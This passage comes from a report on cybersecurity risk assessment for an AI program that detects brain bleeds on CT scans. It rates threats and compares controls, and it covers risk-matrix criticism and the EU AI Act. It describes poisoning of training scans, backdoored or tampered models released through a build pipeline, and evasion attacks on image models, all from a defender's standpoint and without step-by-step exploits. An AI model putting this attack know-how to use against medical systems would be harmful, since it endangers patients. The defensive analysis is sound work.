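| 5 | Acceptable | Attempt to mitigate | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| 4 | Acceptable | Attempt to mitigate | Attempt to mitigate | Unacceptable |
| 3 | Acceptable | Acceptable | Attempt to mitigate | Attempt to mitigate |
| 2 | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Attempt to mitigate |
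| 1 | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Attempt to mitigate |

"Attempt to mitigate" means the company can accept the risk but should still add any feasible controls that are reasonable in time and cost. If a risk is unacceptable, the company has to mitigate it, and if it can't reduce the risk any further, it has to document an analysis of the risks and benefits.

### Four threats before any controls

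The ratings below are illustrative and aren't Giese's. They assume an unencrypted connection between the router and the node, and a single login factor for each account.

| Threat | Proximity | Ease | Exploitability | Severity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered images on the hospital network | 3 | 3 | 3 | Serious | Attempt to mitigate |
| Tampered model released through the build pipeline | 5 | 3 | 4 | Serious | Unacceptable |
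| Poisoning through the stored images | 5 | 2 | 4 (3.5 rounded up) | Serious | Unacceptable |
| Exposure of the stored images | 5 | 5 | 5 | Moderate | Unacceptable |

To alter an image, the attacker needs access to the hospital's network and some knowledge of how hospital systems exchange scans. Researchers have altered scans in transit at a working hospital, so a lower rating for ease would be hard to defend. The attacker doesn't need AI expertise, because substituting a healthy patient's scan would hide a bleed as well as a subtle change would. A missed bleed counts as a loss of essential clinical performance.

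The build pipeline is the software that assembles and releases new versions. An attacker could reach it over the internet with a developer's stolen password and send a modified model to every hospital at once.

Poisoning is harder because the attacker needs a stolen credential that allows changes to the cloud storage, and the altered scans must then get into the next training set without causing a failure in testing. The current model isn't affected, so the severity rating applies to the next version the company would train.

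For the exposure threat, suppose an employee makes the storage public by mistake, so that anyone on the internet could copy the scans without logging in. The severity is moderate if the anonymisation works. A cautious team might rate it serious, because the storage could hold thousands of head scans and software may be able to reconstruct a face from one scan. The risk is "unacceptable" in the matrix at either severity.

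Giese rates the tampered model much lower, with minor exploitability and moderate severity. An attack over the internet scores at least (5 + 1) / 2 = 3 on his exploitability scale, so a minor rating is hard to reach. The matrix gives "acceptable" for minor exploitability and moderate severity, so the company wouldn't need any control against a malicious model. Yet his risk table shows "attempt to mitigate" for this combination. It also shows "acceptable" for negligible exploitability and serious severity, where the matrix has "attempt to mitigate". Five of the table's 14 results conflict with the matrix. A team that adapts the example could avoid such conflicts by having a spreadsheet look up the results in the matrix. Giese's table also has no rating for the stored images, although his threat list includes their corruption and exposure.

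### Ratings after controls, and with automatic retraining

Suppose the company adds these controls:

- For altered images, it encrypts the connection and has the router and node prove their identities with certificates.
- For the tampered model, it requires a multifactor login and a second engineer's approval, and the server checks a digital signature before it activates a model.
- For poisoning, it gives very few accounts permission to change stored scans, requires a multifactor login for them, and tests each new version on scans from another source.
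- For exposure, it blocks public access to the storage and requires a multifactor login.

Then suppose it changes the product so that the system retrains the model on the stored scans every month and releases the retrained model without human review. The table shows the exploitability score and the result at each stage.

| Threat | After controls | After controls, with automatic retraining |
|---|---|---|
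| Altered images | 2 (from 3 and 1): attempt to mitigate | 2 (from 3 and 1): attempt to mitigate |
| Tampered model | 3 (from 5 and 1): attempt to mitigate | 4 (from 5 and 2): unacceptable |
| Poisoning | 3 (from 5 and 1): attempt to mitigate | 4 (from 5 and 2): unacceptable |
| Exposure | 4 (from 5 and 2): attempt to mitigate | 4 (from 5 and 2): attempt to mitigate |

After the controls, all four threats have the same result. The controls leave severity unchanged, so none of the three serious threats can reach "acceptable", however difficult the attack becomes. The result for exposure now depends on its severity rating. If the team considers the leak serious, the result is still "unacceptable" and the company has to do more, such as deleting old scans.

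Automatic retraining makes poisoning easier because no engineer looks at the scans before the system trains on them. It also removes the second engineer's approval of each new model, so an intruder in the pipeline has one less obstacle. The company could bring both threats back to 3 by having someone approve every version before release. It would lose some convenience but could still collect scans and train the model automatically.

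The threat from altered images gets worse, but its rating doesn't change because the team had already given it the highest severity in the matrix. The server saves a copy of every scan it receives, so a scan that an attacker alters at one hospital could end up in the training data and affect patients at all the others.

### What the scores hide

An attack that anyone could attempt over the internet but hardly anyone could complete (5 and 1) scores 3, and so does a moderately difficult attack from inside the hospital network (3 and 3). These attacks need different controls. The company can do little about who reaches an internet service, so it has to keep the first attack difficult. For the second, it could also restrict access to the network.

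Attackers need both access and ability, so a team could take the lower of the two scores instead of the mean. The tampered model would then score 3 before controls and poisoning 2, and both results would change from "unacceptable" to "attempt to mitigate". Taking the lower score is more logical but less cautious, especially if new tools make difficult attacks easier. Recording both scores beside the result would let a reader see which one it depends on.

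Proximity is also a poor fit for supply-chain attacks. Suppose a technician at a data vendor alters scans before delivery, without ever coming near the device or its network. One assessor might score proximity as 5 because the attack works from anywhere, and another might score it as 1 because the attack takes long-term access to the vendor's office. If ease is 2, exploitability comes out as 4 for the first assessor and 2 for the second, and only the first would rate a serious threat unacceptable.

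For supply-chain threats, manufacturers could replace proximity with the position an attacker would need to hold. Level 1 might mean an employee who can release new versions, level 3 an employee of a contracted supplier, and level 5 anyone who can upload data.

The order of the proximity levels is also worth checking, because Bluetooth scores higher than a hospital network. A Bluetooth attacker usually has to be nearby, but malware can give someone on another continent access to the hospital network.

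### Cox's criticism of risk matrices

The best-known criticism of risk matrices is Tony Cox's 2008 article "What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?". Julian Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner who defends matrices, summarises its main objections. Matrices can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes or rate a smaller risk above a larger one, and their categories are a poor basis for dividing up a budget. Cox calculated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of risks.

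Even a small risk matrix can rank threats wrongly. Suppose a team calls a threat's likelihood high if its yearly chance is at least 50%, and its severity high if it would harm at least 50 patients. The team rates the threat as high if both are high, medium if only one is, and low if neither is.

| Attack | Chance per year | Patients harmed | Expected patients harmed per year | Matrix rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
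| Frequent but small | 60% | 15 | 9 | Medium |
| In between | 40% | 35 | 14 | Low |
| Rare but large | 10% | 65 | 6.5 | Medium |

The attack with the greatest expected harm gets the lowest rating. All three examples satisfy

chance = 0.75 − (patients harmed / 100)

For attacks that fit this formula, every risk rated low has an expected harm of at least 12.5 patients a year, and every risk rated medium has at most that. A team that always treated medium risks before low ones would get the order wrong every time, whereas a coin toss would be right half the time. The blog Eight to Late (2009) explains that this can happen when probability falls as impact rises, and that this pattern is quite common. The pattern seems plausible in security, where automated password guessing is constant but usually does little damage, and carefully planned attacks are rarer and more harmful.

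*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* applies only partly to Giese's matrix, because exploitability isn't a probability. Without probabilities, nobody can calculate expected harm to check whether the matrix ranked two threats correctly. The paper's objection about resolution applies directly, because all four threats in the example had the same result after controls.

In another post, Julian Talbot replies that the article's only table of consequences is poor and that the article lacks proper descriptions of likelihood. Better definitions would reduce arguments between assessors, who often disagree even about CVSS scores. But a matrix with three possible results would still give many of 20 threats the same result.

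Cox also suggested, as a minimum standard, that every risk in the top category should be greater than every risk in the bottom one. This implies that no top-category cell may share an edge with a bottom-category cell. Giese's matrix passes this check because an "attempt to mitigate" cell always lies between "unacceptable" and "acceptable" cells. The matrix is therefore reasonable for first sorting risks into three groups, as long as the team doesn't use it to order the work within each group.

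A team can instead estimate actual quantities. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats Cox's fuel leakage example, in which a matrix ranks two hazards in the wrong order. Its researchers are developing RISKEE, a quantitative tool based on attack trees, which break an attacker's goal into the steps needed to reach it. For poisoning, a team might estimate a 5% to 20% chance that someone steals a suitable credential during the product's life, and a 10% to 50% chance that the poisoned scans then get through the checks. Multiplying these gives a 0.5% to 10% chance that both happen. The width of that range shows how uncertain the team is, which a score of 3 doesn't. If a human review reduced the second estimate to 2% to 10%, the result would fall to 0.1% to 2%.

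These numbers would still be guesses, more useful for comparing two designs than for proving to a regulator that a risk is small.

The publisher Wolters Kluwer recommends that teams spend less time on scores. It advises them to map out how an accident could happen, identify the critical controls and make sure they are adequate and reliable, rather than debate whether a probability is a 3 or a 4. In the example system, the critical control against altered images is a connection encrypted with TLS, the standard way to encrypt network connections. Giese's requirement for it applies only "when TLS is supported by the connected site", so a hospital without TLS would lack the main control. The team could discover this by checking its list of customers, without scoring anything.

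### Comparing the controls

FDA recommends controls from eight categories: authentication, authorisation, cryptography, integrity of code and data, confidentiality, event logging, recovery, and updates. A manufacturer can use others if it traces them to the risks they address. For each control, FDA wants evidence that it is in place and that testing has shown it to be effective. This evidence is easier to get for some controls than for others.

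| Control | What it stops | Main cost | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | People without permission reading or changing scans, models or settings | Managing accounts and keys | Direct tests with the wrong credentials |
| Signed data and models | Undetected changes after signing | Protecting the signing key | Direct tests with altered files |
| Varied data suppliers | Reliance on patterns that only one supplier's data contains | More contracts and more checking | Comparison of accuracy by supplier |
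| Rate limits | Attacks that need many queries or downloads in a short time | Possible delays to genuine scans | Direct tests, and a calculation of how long an attack would take |
| Output checks | Wrong results that differ noticeably from expected ones | False alarms and staff time | Trials with deliberately altered inputs or models |
| Adversarial training | Many small changes to the input | More computation, and often some accuracy on ordinary scans | Trials against known attacks |
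| Differential privacy | Inferences from the model about single patients | Often some accuracy, particularly for small groups | A mathematical proof, if the developers implement it correctly |

Direct tests can be expensive. Giese estimates that a penetration test costs about $5,000 to $30,000 for one web application and over $100,000 for a complex system with several components. But a correct signature check will still reject an altered file next year, as long as nobody steals the key or breaks the cryptography. Success against last year's evasion attacks is weaker evidence that a device will withstand next year's.

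**Altered images.** Only one of Giese's three controls against patient mix-ups, the encrypted connection, does much to protect the image. The identifier check won't detect a change to the image, and the list of permitted addresses is weak if the attacker controls the network and can imitate a permitted address. Encryption covers only the connection between the router and the node, so it doesn't help if the attacker alters the scan before it reaches the router.

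A signature added to each image by the scanner would cover the whole route. The manufacturer can't introduce this alone, because the scanner also has to support it. If the scanner sends a separate copy straight to the hospital's archive, the node could instead compare the two images. The node would then need permission to read the archive, so an intruder in the node could steal more.

Adversarial training changes the model itself. During training, the developers search for the small change that does most damage to each scan and train the model on the altered version:

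choose the parameters θ that minimise the average of max L(f(x + δ), y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

Adversarial training searches for small input changes that cause the model to make errors, then trains the model on the changed inputs. If the search takes ten steps, each training update needs about eleven gradient calculations instead of one. The resulting model resists small changes of the kind the developers searched for. Encryption should come first, because adversarial training offers no protection if the attacker substitutes a healthy patient's scan.

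Giese's controls for a tampered model are code review and controlled deployment, in which the server accepts models only from an approved registry and checks each one's hash. Code review may catch a malicious change to the training or release scripts, but not a backdoor in the parameters. The hash check will detect a substituted file only if the attacker can't also replace the expected hash. A digital signature is safer if the signing key is kept outside the build pipeline, because an intruder in the pipeline can't forge a signature without the key.

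As a simple output check, the company could run the model on 50 fixed scans every night and compare the scores with those it recorded at approval. A locked model on the same hardware should give the same scores, so even a small difference would be worth investigating. The check wouldn't catch a backdoor already in the approved version, or one that left those 50 scores unchanged.

**Poisoning.** Recording each scan's hash on arrival would let the company detect later changes, but not changes made before the scan arrived. The company could also limit the share of training scans from any one hospital, but a percentage limit allows more poisoned scans as the dataset grows. Given Souly and colleagues' results for language models, a fixed maximum number of scans per hospital would be more cautious until someone tests similar image models.

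Scans from a different supplier make a useful test set because an attacker who alters the stored images can't alter those scans too, though the test could still miss a backdoor.

**Exposure.** Access control is the main control against exposure. Encryption protects the stored files if a disk or backup is stolen, but the cloud service decrypts them for anyone who logs in with the right credential. A daily download limit would slow down an intruder who has that credential. With 50,000 scans in storage and a limit of 500 a day, copying them all would take 100 days, which gives the company time to notice.

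Differential privacy doesn't protect the files at all. It limits what someone can learn from a model trained on them. In the strictest version, for any two training sets D and D′ that differ in one patient's record, and any set S of possible models,

P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S)

Here ε is the privacy budget and is unrelated to pixels. Developers usually achieve differential privacy by limiting each record's influence on every training step and adding random noise. If an attacker starts with a 50% belief that a patient's scan was in the training data, the model can raise that belief to at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε). This maximum is 73% for a budget of 1 but 99.97% for a budget of 8, so calling a model "differentially private" means little without stating ε.

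Rate limits similarly help protect the model. A black-box evasion attack might need 1,000 queries. If a hospital sends 100 scans a day and the limit is 200, an attacker with the hospital's credentials has 100 spare queries a day and needs ten days. But the limit could also block genuine scans after a major accident, so it would be safer for it to trigger an alarm than to reject scans.

Deleting the stored scans would eliminate the risk of poisoning through the storage and the risk of the storage being exposed. The company would then have to get scans for future versions of the model elsewhere, perhaps from vendors with risks of their own. If it has no definite plan to retrain the model, keeping the scans brings risk without much benefit.

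### Selecting controls with SAFE-AI

*SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025) describes how to select a list of controls for a given threat. Its MITRE researchers wrote mainly for US government agencies, which choose security controls from a catalogue called NIST SP 800-53. In April 2025 NIST hadn't yet revised the catalogue for AI, so the researchers identified 100 existing controls that AI may affect.

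The method divides a system into four elements: the environment (network, computing and storage), the AI platform (the software that runs the model), the model, and the data used to train it. The team takes an attack from ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and considers it for each element. The framework describes the concern in words, lists catalogue controls for the relevant elements and explains what risk may remain. Assessors later use prepared questions to interview the people responsible for the system.

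For data poisoning, the environment controls protect the network boundary and data in transit. For the training data, the list adds monitoring, checks on incoming data, removal of unnecessary functions and limits on what people can do without logging in. Kressel and colleagues also recommend cleaning and validating data before use, and continual testing. They warn that these checks may fail if the reference data is incomplete or doesn't represent what the system encounters in use. In the example system, this could happen if the clean test set came from adult patients and the attacker poisoned only children's scans.

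The entry for data poisoning leaves out access enforcement and least privilege, the catalogue's two basic controls on permissions, though both appear in the entry for stolen models. A team that followed that entry alone could therefore forget to restrict who may change the stored scans. The researchers acknowledge a different gap in the entries for model tampering and data exposure, which is that access controls don't stop an insider who already has permission.

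*SAFE-AI* also says that a company must treat a model as sensitive if it changes while processing sensitive data, because the model could later leak that data. If the model doesn't change, the processing can't create this risk. Under automatic retraining, every monthly version in the example would need the same protection as the scans.

The method helps a team find controls it might have missed, and its residual-risk notes are a good starting point for the team's own. It doesn't determine which controls are sufficient, and the entries for these threats include no measurements of how well the controls work. The team still needs its ratings and tests to choose between controls. Kressel and colleagues leave out explainability because they don't consider it directly related to security.

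### Justifying a decision to add no control

Manufacturers don't have to fix every weakness, but they have to record a decision about each one, including those a penetration tester labels "informational". Giese generally expects companies to fix critical vulnerabilities before release, along with high-rated ones that no other control contains. Less severe ones can remain if the record covers their exploitability, their effect on the device, any compensating controls and the residual risk. He treats an unresolved entry from the government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities as a reason to delay release, unless there is unusually strong evidence that attackers can't use it in the product.

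A control can also do more harm than the threat. The hospitals using the CT program see 24,000 patients with bleeds a year. If adversarial training lowered the program's detection rate on ordinary scans from 95% to 94%, the program would miss 240 more bleeds every year, with or without an attack. Even if the training stopped every evasion attack, it would be justified only if those attacks would otherwise cause more than 240 missed bleeds a year on average. These figures are invented, but a manufacturer could measure the loss of accuracy on its own model and make the same comparison.

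For that decision, the company might record that it tested adversarial training, measured the loss of accuracy, and chose an encrypted connection instead. It should also record what would make it reconsider, such as a training method that doesn't reduce accuracy or a hospital that can't encrypt its connection. The absence of known attacks would be a poor reason by itself, because attacks on models can go unnoticed.

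For a risk in the "attempt to mitigate" category, the team has to explain why further controls aren't feasible or would cost too much. Cheap controls are often worth adding even where the matrix doesn't require them. One risk in Giese's example is a dispute over whether a hospital sent a particular scan. His ratings make this risk acceptable under the matrix, but logging each transfer costs little and would settle the dispute.

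Leaving encryption to the hospital transfers the risk rather than accepting it, so the manufacturer still has to assess the risk and explain it to the user. FDA also wants manufacturers to plan for the end of a product's support and consider whether the user can take over the responsibility. A large hospital may be able to isolate an unsupported device on its network, but a patient with an insulin app probably can't.

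### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

In the European Union, some of these choices will become legal duties. *Article 15*, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. The instructions for use must state the level of accuracy and how the provider measured it. The systems must also resist outsiders' attempts to exploit weaknesses and alter their use, outputs or performance.

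The article names several attacks specific to AI: data poisoning, poisoning of pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes (evasion), attacks on confidentiality, and the exploitation of model flaws. Providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control such attacks "where appropriate", and the measures must suit the circumstances and the risks. A manufacturer could therefore argue that its device doesn't need adversarial training, if its assessment supports this. But it couldn't reasonably ignore evasion without assessing it, because the article names it.

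The EU AI Act covers accidental and deliberate failures in separate paragraphs. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that both can change a model's output, for instance through an ordinary shift in the input data or an attacker's alteration. If a new scanner made every image darker, that would be a robustness problem, but if an intruder darkened the images, it would be a cybersecurity problem. One test with darkened scans could provide evidence for both.

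The article also requires providers of systems that keep learning after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs. This would matter if the example system used its own scores as labels when it retrained. A scan with a bleed that the model missed in March would then enter April's training set labelled as healthy.

These duties don't yet apply to medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them until 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by existing EU safety laws. Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* explains that the rules cover medical devices that are AI systems, or that use one as a safety component, if EU device law requires an independent body to assess them. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the new date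 is fixed regardless of when technical standards are ready, so companies shouldn't plan on another extension.

A manufacturer that follows an official harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that only one such standard has appeared, on quality management, and that the rest are still in development. Those may well be late, and for now manufacturers have to judge for themselves what "appropriate" cybersecurity means.

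The duties could also become narrower. The Omnibus allows the Commission to limit specific requirements, including those in Article 15, where device law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases.

A manufacturer that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a device model before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. The Omnibus's explanation of this exemption doesn't say whether retraining on new scans counts as a significant change, so a company that plans to retrain its AI model every month shouldn't rely on it.
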